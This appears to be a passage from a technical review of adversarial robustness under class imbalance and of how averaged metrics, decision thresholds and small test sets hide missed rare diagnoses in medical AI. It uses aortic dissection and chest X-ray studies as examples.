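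Under a PGD attack at 8/255, a network with standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 29.3% overall and 1.0% on the rarest class. Most of the errors on the rarest class would have occurred without the attack, as the network recognised only 12.7% of that class's unaltered pictures. But its correct answers were also easier to change on the rarest class, where PGD flipped 92% of them, compared with 44% overall.

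In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) found that a network trained on the balanced collection spread its predictions for altered pictures about evenly across the ten classes. A network trained on the long-tailed version assigned most altered pictures to the common classes, as one would expect if the boundaries between classes had moved toward the rare ones.

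A long-tailed collection is also smaller than the full one, and that alone could make a network fragile. Wu, Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by training on a balanced collection of the same reduced size. Accuracy was lower in every class than with the full collection, but it did not decline steadily from common classes to rare ones. With the long-tailed data, the common classes were even more robust than in the balanced collections. The common class also benefits from imbalance in the two-class calculation, where its robust error after ordinary training is 0.4% at r = 1,000, compared with 6.7% when the classes are equal.

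### Methods that protect the tail

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several training methods for this problem, most of which try to undo the shift of the dividing line.

A network's final weights tend to be smaller for rare classes, so Wu, Liu and colleagues' method, RoBal, replaces the last layer with one that compares only directions and ignores size. It also requires larger safety margins in training and adjusts each class's score for its frequency. With a large network on CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 32.0% under AutoAttack and from 62.3% to 74.5% on unaltered pictures.

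Li and colleagues' method, REAT, changes the attack used in training so that the altered pictures spread more evenly over the classes. It also trains the network to keep rare classes apart from the others in its internal representation. They report a gain of 0.94 percentage points over RoBal under AutoAttack.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) examined RoBal's components and found that nearly all of its benefit came from one, the balanced softmax loss. This loss adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training. The addition favours common classes and is removed when the network is used, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. Their simplified method, AT-BSL, reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as RoBal, with about half the training time and memory. Adding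 random changes to the training images, such as rotations and colour shifts, raised accuracy to 6.66 points above RoBal's in a larger network.

Cho and colleagues first train a teacher network adversarially on a small, balanced subset of the data, made by repeating images from rare classes and dropping some from common ones. They then train the main network with AT-BSL's loss plus a term that rewards agreement with the teacher. This is called self-distillation because both networks have the same design.

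The table gives their results on CIFAR-10-LT with a smaller network. Each result comes from the point in training where overall accuracy under PGD was highest. AWP is another general form of adversarial training and does not correct for class imbalance. The last column is the drop in accuracy on the rarest class under PGD, divided by the accuracy on that class's unaltered pictures.

| Method | All classes, PGD | All classes, AutoAttack | Rarest class, unaltered | Rarest class, PGD | Correct answers on rarest class flipped |
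|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 29.3% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| AWP | 32.4% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 96% |
| RoBal | 35.3% | 28.8% | 70.4% | 33.1% | 53% |
| REAT | 36.0% | 32.5% | 69.5% | 29.1% | 58% |
| AT-BSL | 35.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Self-distillation | 38.9% | 34.3% | 73.8% | 36.9% | 50% |

Correcting for class imbalance clearly helps. All four specialised methods raised accuracy on unaltered pictures of the rarest class from 12.7% to more than 60%, and they also made the answers harder to flip. I am much less confident in the exact ranking of the four methods.

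RoBal's figures depend on the choice of attack. Its overall accuracy drops from 35.3% under PGD to 28.8% under AutoAttack, the largest gap in the table. Wu, Liu and colleagues had themselves warned of false gains, after one way of rescaling a network's outputs raised accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1% but left accuracy under AutoAttack at about 28%. The rescaling disrupts PGD's search for a misleading input without making the network harder to fool. Li and colleagues attribute most of RoBal's apparent robustness to a similar weakness in the search. Cho and colleagues tested the rarest class only with PGD, so RoBal's 33.1% on that class is probably too high.

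The gains also depend on when training stops. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD on the rarest class had fallen to 15.9% for RoBal and 8.7% for AT-BSL, while self-distillation kept 36.2%. The 20.3-point improvement that Cho and colleagues report in their abstract is the gap between self-distillation and RoBal at this stage. At the best stopping points, the gap is 3.8 points. In a larger network, the accuracy of self-distillation also fell, from 33.7% at its best point to 12.7% at the end.

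Self-distillation's advantage over AT-BSL shrinks further as classes become more imbalanced. On a 100-class dataset with an imbalance ratio of 10, self-distillation reached 17.9% accuracy under PGD attack on the ten rarest classes, compared with 12.4% for AT-BSL. At a ratio of 50, self-distillation reached 5.2% and AT-BSL 4.2%. The ratio for aortic dissection among patients with chest pain is about 1,000.

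Two later methods use different signals to decide which classes to focus on in training. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 40 rounds of ordinary training, then switches to adversarial training that gives more weight to classes with high current error, whatever their size. At an imbalance ratio of 10, its accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged across the ten classes, was 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for AT-BSL. On trucks, the rarest class, accuracy under PGD rose from 19% to 27%. The published percentages fit a test set with 278 dogs, 215 frogs, 166 horses, 129 ships and 100 trucks, so the gain on trucks appears to come from eight pictures and could be chance. TAET also did clearly better on frogs, horses and ships, so a real improvement on rare classes is likely.

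In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce RobustLT, which trains with larger perturbations for rare classes than for common ones and gradually increases both. In the two-class problem, a stronger attack on the rare class pushes its altered cases further into common territory, so the dividing line has to move back toward the common class to include them. Developers can add RobustLT to other methods. Adding it to AT-BSL raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT from 34.6% to 37.5%. TAET alone reached 27.9% in the same experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues found that TAET did better than AT-BSL. Zhang and colleagues used a larger network, more imbalanced data, and a version of AT-BSL with random changes to the training pictures, and any of these could explain the difference.

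### Difficult classes that are not rare

Rarity is only one reason a class can be fragile. On the balanced version of CIFAR-10, Wu, Liu and colleagues found much lower accuracy under attack for birds, cats and deer than for the other classes, even though accuracy on unaltered pictures varied little. Cats were still a weak class in Wang and colleagues' long-tailed experiments, even though they had more training pictures than six other classes.

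Adversarial training can add to these differences. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes it as a cause of imbalance between classes, and notes that randomly cropping training pictures can improve average performance while making some classes much worse. Cho and colleagues' results show a mild case of this. Random changes to the pictures lowered RoBal's accuracy under PGD on the ten rarest of 100 classes from 8.0% to 7.7%, although they raised AT-BSL's from 12.4% to 16.8%.

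The effect of an attack also varied by diagnosis in a chest X-ray audit. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, trained a common type of network on 200 images each of COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They attacked 50 test images from each class with a single-step method that changed no pixel by more than 2.1% of the brightness range. Accuracy fell from 78% to 42% on normal images, from 100% to 72% on COVID-19, and from 90% to 70% on other pneumonia.

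The normal class lost the most correct answers, 18, although in most hospitals it would be the most common of the three. COVID-19 lost 14, so the order of the classes is uncertain. Since all three classes were the same size, the audit can't test the effect of rarity, but it does show that classes can differ in fragility even when none is rarer than the others. The network labelled most of the altered images it got wrong as "other pneumonia", including 24 normal images and 13 with COVID-19. That class was no larger than the other two, whereas on CIFAR-10-LT the altered pictures were misclassified as common classes.

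The attack was also too weak to measure robust error properly. Accuracy rose from 62% to 64% when Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the permitted change. True robust accuracy can't rise, because the larger range includes every change in the smaller one, so the single-step method must have missed some harmful changes.

### Attacks on long-tailed medical data

The problem could be better or worse in hospital data than in CIFAR-10-LT. Researchers made trucks rare in CIFAR-10-LT by discarding pictures at random, so the remaining trucks are ordinary ones, whereas a rare disease can also have subtle signs, unreliable labels and unusual forms. But a developer can collect extra cases of a disease, which reduces the imbalance in training. For a general-purpose language model, nobody knows what value of r to use, because its training text doesn't follow any hospital's mix of diagnoses.

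Some of the tail problem also affects medical models. With standard training, Bhattacharya and colleagues' X-ray model missed nearly all unaltered images from rare classes, so its robust accuracy on those classes must also be close to zero. It is still unclear whether attacks can change a medical model's correct predictions more easily on rare cases than on common ones.

Strong attacks on unprotected networks can't show whether rare classes are easier to mislead, because every class fails. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on five medical image collections. For networks that relied on features a tiny change can disrupt, AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced balanced accuracy to 0%, so accuracy was 0% in every class. Adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%, but these averages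 do not show which classes did worst.

Wang and colleagues' test on skin images may be the only published attack on long-tailed medical data with results for each class. They used DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 images in seven diagnostic categories and an imbalance ratio (largest category to smallest) of 58.66. On unaltered images, balanced accuracy was 48.4% with the defense TAET and 48.6% with another, AT-BSL. Under AutoAttack, it fell to 21.7% and 21.0%. Always giving the same answer would score 14.3%, so neither defense offered much protection.

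TAET did better than the other methods on four of the less common categories. Every method's results varied widely on the two rarest categories. With that imbalance ratio, the rarest category can't have many more than 150 images across training and testing, so this variation is unsurprising. These results are not evidence that robustness declines steadily with rarity in skin images, and none of the categories is an emergency.

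Research on chest X-rays offers little more evidence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of adversarial attacks. Nine tested only two classes, and all 16 drew their conclusions from a single dataset. One study attacked a model for pneumothorax, a medical emergency, and succeeded every time, so it allows no comparison with other diseases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that most medical studies report an overall success rate without systematically exploring how the dataset affects it.

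Ghamizi and colleagues covered 18 diseases and three image collections in their own experiments, but they too report averages over the diseases. On images from the US National Institutes of Health, networks of the same design kept the top diagnosis right under attack in 1.6% to 13.8% of cases, depending on which collection they were trained on. The best network's figure fell from 13.8% to about 3% when the attacker aimed for diagnoses that rarely occur together with the predicted one.

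A more direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would copy the method that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used on everyday pictures. Researchers could take one emergency with plenty of images, such as pneumothorax, train the same network several times with fewer and fewer of those images, and attack every version using the same test images. The disease would also stay the same, so any loss of robustness would come from the missing training images.

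## How average scores and decision thresholds hide missed cases

Hospitals that compare models usually see one number for each, and that number is an average. A model's overall error is the sum of its class errors, each multiplied by that class's share of the cases:

overall error = Σ (share of cases in class k × error on class k)

Robust error follows the same formula.

In the two-class example with 1,000 common cases for every rare one, adversarial training raised overall robust accuracy from 99.56% to 99.91% but lowered it on the rare class from 64% to 21%. Suppose the classifier sees a million common cases and 1,000 emergencies, all under attack. After ordinary training, it misses 364 emergencies and raises about 4,000 false alarms. After adversarial training, it misses 789 emergencies and raises about 70 false alarms. Total errors fall by 80%, but the classifier avoids only about nine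 false alarms for each extra emergency it misses. If a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier with the lower overall score is the better choice.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments with real networks, AWP also had higher overall accuracy under attack than standard adversarial training, but lower accuracy on the rarest class. This is a weak example because accuracy on that class was already near zero with standard adversarial training.

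*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) breaks down the robustness scores of 22 public image models by class. For each picture, it calculates a certified size below which no change can alter the model's answer, or zero if the model already gets the picture wrong. Two of the five models for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, had overall scores of 0.36 and 0.28 but scored 0.000 on at least one class. They probably misclassified nearly all of the unaltered pictures in that class. But each class had only about 50 pictures, so the lowest of 1,000 class scores partly reflects chance.

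A model's average score and its score on its weakest class often improve together. Among the 17 models that Shah and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the one with the best average (0.526) also had the best score on its weakest class (0.335). But the model with the second-best average ranked fifth on its weakest class. Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. That is true of the absolute gap between the best and worst class, but this gap must be small when every score is near zero. By their measure of relative inequality, more robust models mostly treat classes more equally.

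### Accuracy, AUC, average precision and worst-class error

Developers can average a score such as sensitivity over patients (micro-averaging) or over classes (macro-averaging). *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate diagnostic AI, gives the example of a program that distinguishes three kinds of irregular heartbeat. The program's sensitivity is 77% averaged over patients and 69% averaged over classes, because it does worse on the rarer kinds. A third option, weighted averaging, weights each class by its number of cases, so rare classes still count for little. If every patient has exactly one diagnosis, weighted sensitivity is the same as accuracy.

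AUC (also written AUROC) and average precision both measure how well a model ranks patients. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how common the disease is, so many researchers recommend it for rare conditions. Dong and colleagues chose it for the CXR-LT 2026 chest X-ray competition for this reason, and Fazilati and colleagues give similar advice.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. They consider a model that ranks a true case just below a patient without the disease, and compare how much each measure improves if the two swap places. The swap raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. They argue that when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, a measure should instead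 favour corrections near the bottom, where the model has given true cases low scores.

Suppose 10,000 patients include ten with a dissection, and a model ranks nine of them first to ninth. The scores then depend on where it ranks the tenth:

| Rank of the tenth patient | AUC | Average precision | Found if staff check the top 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.950 | 0.900 | No |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.910 | Yes |
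| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |

Moving the patient from 5,000th to 100th place could save a life but adds only 0.01 to average precision. Moving the patient from 100th to 10th adds 0.09, even though staff would have found the dissection at 100th place anyway. AUC increases more with the first move than with the second.

AUC also doesn't show how many alarms are false. If one chest-pain patient in 980 has a dissection, and a program catches 90% of dissections but flags 5% of the other patients, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Staff need to know this percentage, called precision, so any evaluation should include it, although it is no better than AUC as a guide to missed emergencies.

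McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favour groups of patients in whom the disease is more common. In one simulation, the disease affected 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and a program repeatedly picked the best of 15 random adjustments to a model's ranking. Picking by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but picking by AUPRC made it worse in the 1% group. Each group had only 100 simulated patients, so the result for the 1% group is based on about one true case per run. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the two groups had similar rates of the outcome, and fit the theory better where the rates differed more.

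Averaging over classes stops common diseases from dominating the score, but it gives great weight to the few patients with rare ones. The winner of CXR-LT 2026 had a mean average precision of 0.585, against 0.483 for the runner-up. Five of the 30 findings account for about 98% of that lead: emphysema (damaged air sacs), air under the skin, pneumothorax, hydropneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum. On the other 25 findings, the two teams differ by 0.003 on average. Hydropneumothorax alone supplied about a third of the lead, apparently through a single image of one patient.

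Worst-class error is the error on the class where the model does worst, so it isn't averaged across classes. If dissection has its own label, good results on heart attacks can't hide a failure on dissection, but good results on typical dissections could still hide failures on painless ones. A class may also come out worst because it has very few test cases and an unlucky result, so the figure means little without the number of cases in that class.

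### Changing only the threshold

A model that ranks patients well can still miss most of the sick ones. It gives each patient a score, and the program raises an alarm only if that score exceeds a threshold. The CXR-LT 2026 winner had a mean AUC of 0.926, yet its mean sensitivity at a fixed threshold was 29.6%. Among the top six teams, the sixth had the lowest AUC (0.776) and the highest sensitivity (52.0%), but its mean precision was only 17%.

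Many researchers set the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × cases caught ÷ (2 × cases caught + false alarms + cases missed)

The F1 score weights misses and false alarms equally. Suppose ten patients in a test set have an emergency. A high threshold that catches five of them with three false alarms has an F1 of 0.56. A lower threshold that catches nine with 60 false alarms has an F1 of 0.23, so a developer who relies on F1 would choose the high threshold and miss half the emergencies. Even the F2 score, which gives sensitivity more weight, is higher for the high threshold (0.52 compared with 0.41).

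In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters on two collections of chest X-rays. The VinDr-CXR test set has 1,500 images, with 56 positive labels in five tail classes. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 78,946 images, as in the 2024 CXR-LT competition, with 2,889 positive labels in 13 tail classes.

All six variants in the audit use the same network design. The first has standard training. The second uses asymmetric loss, which reduces the influence of images that are easy to recognise as negative, and the third also gives rare classes more weight. The fourth, GroupDRO, concentrates training on the patient group with the highest error. The fifth, the group-weighted variant, uses asymmetric loss with more weight on rare combinations of finding and patient group, such as a rare finding in women. Pham and colleagues set each threshold for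 these five variants by F1 on separate validation data.

The last variant keeps the group-weighted model's scores and changes only the thresholds for tail classes. Each new threshold maximizes sensitivity in the worst-served patient group while ensuring that at least 5% of the flagged images show the finding. In the table, "tail missed" is the false-negative rate averaged over the tail classes, and "worst age group" is that average in the age group with the most misses.

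| Variant | VinDr: mean average precision | VinDr: tail missed | VinDr: worst age group | MIMIC: mean average precision | MIMIC: tail missed | MIMIC: worst age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.611 | 66.5% | 82.2% | 0.224 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.616 | 55.1% | 54.9% | 0.225 | 86.4% | 97.9% |
| Asymmetric loss, class-weighted | 0.588 | 61.4% | 75.6% | 0.225 | 85.1% | 98.2% |
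| GroupDRO | 0.648 | 54.0% | 55.4% | 0.215 | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Group-weighted | 0.635 | 47.1% | 63.3% | 0.223 | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| Group-weighted, new thresholds | 0.635 | 26.9% | 13.3% | 0.223 | 74.1% | 87.3% |

Changing the thresholds cut the tail miss rate from 47.1% to 26.9% on VinDr-CXR and from 86.6% to 74.1% on MIMIC-CXR. Average precision stayed the same because the ranking had not changed. On MIMIC-CXR, the training method made almost no difference. With the new threshold rule, plain asymmetric loss had a tail miss rate of 73.1%, slightly lower than the group-weighted model's.

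The improvement comes with many more alerts. On VinDr-CXR, the model went from assigning 4.9 tail labels per 100 studies to assigning 38.9. Across the whole test set, that is an increase from about 74 to 584, while the set contains only 56 true tail labels. A stricter rule, with a minimum precision of 10%, seems a better compromise, with 18.2 labels per 100 studies and a miss rate of 31.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, the 5% rule raised the number of labels from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies, while the 10% rule raised it only to 7.1 and still lowered the miss rate to 81.1%. Pham and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy that clinicians have to help set, since a radiology department that can't review the extra alerts gains nothing from them.

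The VinDr-CXR percentages rest on very few patients, with only 3 to 19 positive cases in each of the five tail classes. Pham and colleagues warn that this makes estimates for single diseases coarse. Compared with standard training, the final variant reduced misses from 17 to 3 among the 19 calcifications, from 6 to 0 among the 16 cases of interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), and from 9 to 1 among the 11 consolidations (lung filled with fluid or pus). Pneumothorax, the clearest emergency of the five, hardly benefited. The published averages are consistent with a drop from four misses to three among its seven cases. For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), they are consistent with no change, at two misses among three cases.

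On those counts, the final variant missed 9 of 56 cases, or 16%. The official figure is higher, at 26.9%, because it averages the miss rates for the five classes, so three patients with atelectasis count as much as 19 with calcification. A hospital could not see from either figure that most of the benefit went to findings other than pneumothorax.

The figures for patient groups are even less reliable. Many combinations of finding and group had five or fewer positive cases. On VinDr-CXR, the worst age group had a lower miss rate than patients overall (13.3% against 26.9%), probably because 69% of the test images had no recorded age. MIMIC-CXR has far more cases, but software took its labels from reports, so some apparent misses may be patients who never had the finding. The general result is still convincing, because the new thresholds reduced misses on both collections with every training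 method Pham and colleagues tried.

### Slightly altered X-rays

Thresholds also affect what happens when an image changes. The CXR-LT 2026 organisers made one altered copy of each test image and ran every team's model on the same copies. They enlarged or shrank each image by 10%, shifted it by 10% of its size in each direction, and added random noise to half the copies. These changes are visible but ordinary, like those from a different machine or a badly positioned patient.

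The winner's mean average precision fell from 0.585 to 0.529. The other five leading teams' scores fell by between 0.027 and 0.093. On the separate task of recognising six findings without labelled training images, the best score fell from 0.432 to 0.360.

The results reported by Dong and colleagues suggest that the alterations affected threshold-dependent measures more than ranking measures, although their paper states the opposite. The winner's mean AUC fell only from 0.926 to 0.903, but its mean sensitivity fell from 29.6% to 19.4%, a loss of about a third. For all six teams, sensitivity fell by a larger proportion than average precision did. This is likely because the alterations lowered the scores of many true cases together, which left their order largely intact but pushed some of them below a fixed threshold.

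Dong and colleagues broke down the results by disease frequency for the unaltered images, but for the altered ones they report only averages over all 30 findings. Readers therefore can't tell whether scores fell more for rare findings. They can't infer it from the averages either, because a single image can shift an average substantially. If the winner's model had ranked the only hydropneumothorax image second instead of first, that alone would have lowered its overall score by 0.017, almost a third of the drop.

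The test also applied one random alteration to each image and did not search for harmful ones, so it measured how much ordinary variation lowers the average score. Robust error could be much higher.

### The best average model at a new hospital

An average can also mislead a hospital choosing among models trained elsewhere. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested this with 1,800 models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. They trained the models on four collections of X-rays and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

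They then had a program search for a subset of the new images on which this relationship reversed. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images. The program chose the images using one group of models, and Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on others. Neither chance nor difficult images alone can explain the reversal, because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero.

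The two correlations are compatible because overall accuracy is again a weighted average. A model that loses one percentage point of accuracy on 77% of the images still improves overall if it gains at least 3.4 points on the other 23%.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The measurements don't support a claim that strong. The range comes from seven tests on different kinds of data, with 6% for recognising objects in sketches and about 75% for chest X-rays. A negative correlation shows only a tendency across many models, so the top model didn't necessarily come last, and the correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lost. Because an optimisation program picked the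 images, a hospital couldn't easily tell which of its patients belong to the subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that models that improved overall did worse on patients with disorders of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central shadow of the heart and great vessels). An aortic dissection can widen that shadow, although most widened shadows have other causes.

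Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that learn from images and text together, without training them further. The reversal did not appear in these models, whose accuracy on the familiar X-rays and on the selected subset had a correlation of 0.94. The researchers caution against taking this as robustness, because either none of the images were familiar to these models in the intended sense or the models had already seen all of them in training.

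## How many cases and variations a test needs

Even when a test scores aortic dissection separately, a weak model can get a perfect score by luck if the test includes few cases of it. A model that misses a quarter of all dissections would still catch all seven in the Boston benchmark 13% of the time.

### What a perfect score proves

Let p be the share of all dissections that a model misses. If the n cases in a test are independent of one another, the model catches all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The miss rate at which a perfect score has exactly a 5% chance is

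p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call p_max the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, upper limit with 95% confidence. A model with a miss rate above p_max would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The probability that the tested model's miss rate is below p_max need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the model seemed likely to be before the test.

For seven cases the limit is 35%, so catching all seven Boston dissections would support only a sensitivity above 65%. To support a sensitivity above 95%, a model has to catch 59 out of 59, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%. To support a sensitivity above 99%, it has to catch 299 out of 299.

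The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p_max is roughly 3 ÷ n. Even at n = 20, this approximation gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, and Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

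The rule puts an upper limit on the miss rate, but it doesn't limit the number of future misses in the same way. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, calculate that after n cases without an event, one can be only 87.5% to 93.75% confident of at most three events in the next n. They suggest a "rule of four" for this purpose, so a hospital whose model has caught 59 dissections in a row should allow for up to four misses in the next 59.

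Some statisticians prefer a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives about 350 clean cases for an upper limit of 1% with this interval. The exact number is 368 for a limit below 1% and 72 for a limit below 5%.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 98% would catch all 59 of 59 cases only 30% of the time. Testers can allow some misses if they use more cases. One miss in 93 cases, or four in 181, also supports a sensitivity above 95%, and the 98% model would pass the 181-case test 70% of the time. Testers have to choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough.

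Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur writes about tests for harmful output from AI models, but the calculation works for missed diagnoses too. To compare a model that misses 5% of dissections with one that misses 2.5%, divide their chances of a perfect score:

(0.975 ÷ 0.95)^59 = 4.6

A perfect score on 59 cases therefore multiplies the odds that the hospital has the better model by 4.6. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it has the worse one is still about 18%. A hospital that considers deploying the worse model 100 times as bad as delaying the better one would need a factor of 100, which takes 178 cases without an error.

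### From cases to emergency visits

Alter, Eskin and Allegra (2015), in *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare*, counted 782 dissections in 9.5 million consecutive visits to 33 emergency departments in New York and New Jersey. That is one in 12,200 visits (95% confidence interval 11,400 to 13,100). The table shows how many visits would contain, on average, a given number of dissections at this rate and at the higher rate from southern Sweden.

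| Dissections, all caught | Sensitivity supported | Visits at the American rate | Visits at the Swedish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | above 65% | 85,000 | 55,000 |
| 16 | above 83% | 195,000 | 126,000 |
| 59 | above 95% | 720,000 | 465,000 |
| 299 | above 99% | 3.65 million | 2.36 million |

The busiest of the American departments had 80,000 visits a year, so it would need nine years to see 59 dissections and 46 years to see 299. A tester would need about 880,000 visits at the American rate to have a 95% chance of getting at least 59. Alter and colleagues wrote that a prospective study of 100 dissections would need 1.2 million visits, which they called "an overwhelming task".

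Restricting the test to patients with chest pain and no injury would reduce the visits needed from 720,000 to about 58,000, if one in 980 such patients has a dissection. But that rate comes from dividing all 782 dissections by the number of chest-pain visits, and Alter and colleagues note that 20% of dissections cause no chest pain. The test would therefore probably need more than 58,000 visits. It would also exclude patients without chest pain, whose dissections may well be harder for a model to detect.

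Testing a claim about a subtype requires 59 cases of that subtype. About 6% of dissections cause no pain, so finding 59 painless ones would take roughly 12 million visits, more than the American database contains. Anaphylaxis cases are much easier to find. At the Thai hospital's rate, finding 59 episodes would take about 20,000 visits, although finding 59 without skin signs would take about 440,000.

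### Why 32 rewordings count as about one case

A tester who can't find 59 patients could write a short description of one patient, called a vignette, and reword it 58 times. The 59 answers would not be independent. If the model misses the dissection because the patient has no pain, it will probably miss it in every wording.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data*, traces to Kish's work in 1965:

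design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants of each vignette. The intra-class correlation ρ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between vignettes. If ρ is 0, every variant counts as a full case. If ρ is 1, the model gives the same result on every variant of a vignette, and all of them together count as one. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of cases. For 32 variants of one vignette with a correlation of 0.9,

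design effect = 1 + 31 × 0.9 = 28.9

effective number of cases = 32 ÷ 28.9 = 1.1

Adding more variants barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or 1.11 in this example.

Kaur warns that putting an effective number into the binomial formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each vignette has its own miss rate. If a model misses 5% of cases on average and ρ is 0.9, it would get all 32 variants of a vignette right 93% of the time, compared with 95% for a single case and 19% for 32 independent cases. By this method, a perfect score on 42 vignettes with 32 variants each would support a sensitivity above 95%. That is 17 fewer vignettes than a test with one version of each would need, but the tester would have to check 1,344 answers.

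The correct value of ρ is uncertain. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to four equivalent wordings in different documentation styles. For the three most consistent models, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was between 0.75 and 0.80. If ρ were 0.75, 32 variants of one case would count as only 1.3 independent cases, though kappa for answers is not the same as ρ for misses. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording an ethical dilemma changed fewer than 9% of decisions, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the models saw the same text again.

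Other models and wordings give less consistent answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that, among medical models that read images and text, some changed their answers after rewording 11 times as often as others. Switching between asking whether a finding was present and asking whether it was absent changed 25% to 35% of answers.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. The standard error of the score was 1.88 times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping of translations by problem. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions carry as much information as about 700 independent ones. In studies that randomise groups of people, most correlations are lower still, between 0 and 0.20 according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. At a ρ of 0.1, 32 variants would count as nearly eight cases,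 so a tester who borrowed a typical value from such studies could greatly overstate the evidence from rewordings.

Testers can estimate ρ from the results if the model makes some mistakes. If the model scores perfectly, the results have no variance, so testers can't estimate ρ. The safest course is then to count each vignette once.

Running the same vignette repeatedly is similarly limited, because it shows how much a model's answers vary by chance but not how the model would do on other patients. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and even unlimited reruns would remove only two thirds of the variance in the average score.

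### Average failure rate and worst case

Rewordings are more useful for measuring how stable a model's answers are for the same patient. A tester can measure the average failure rate, which is how often a random rewording causes a miss, or the robust error, which is the share of vignettes where at least one allowed rewording does. The two can be very different. If a model fails on one in every 100 wordings of every vignette, its average failure rate is 1% and its robust error is 100%. If it fails on every wording of one vignette in 100, both are 1%.

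If a model fails on 2% of a vignette's possible wordings and the tester draws n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.98^n

This chance is 33% with 20 variants and 87% with 100, and a tester would need 149 to raise it to 95%. The draws are independent here because the vignette has a fixed failure rate, but ρ measures how much that rate differs between vignettes.

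An average failure rate of 2% could also come from a model that fails on 2% of vignettes, however they are worded. Testing 100 variants of one vignette would then reveal a failure only 2% of the time, while testing one variant each of 100 vignettes would reveal at least one 87% of the time. So for a fixed number of answers, testing new vignettes gives a better estimate of the average rate than testing more variants of the same ones.

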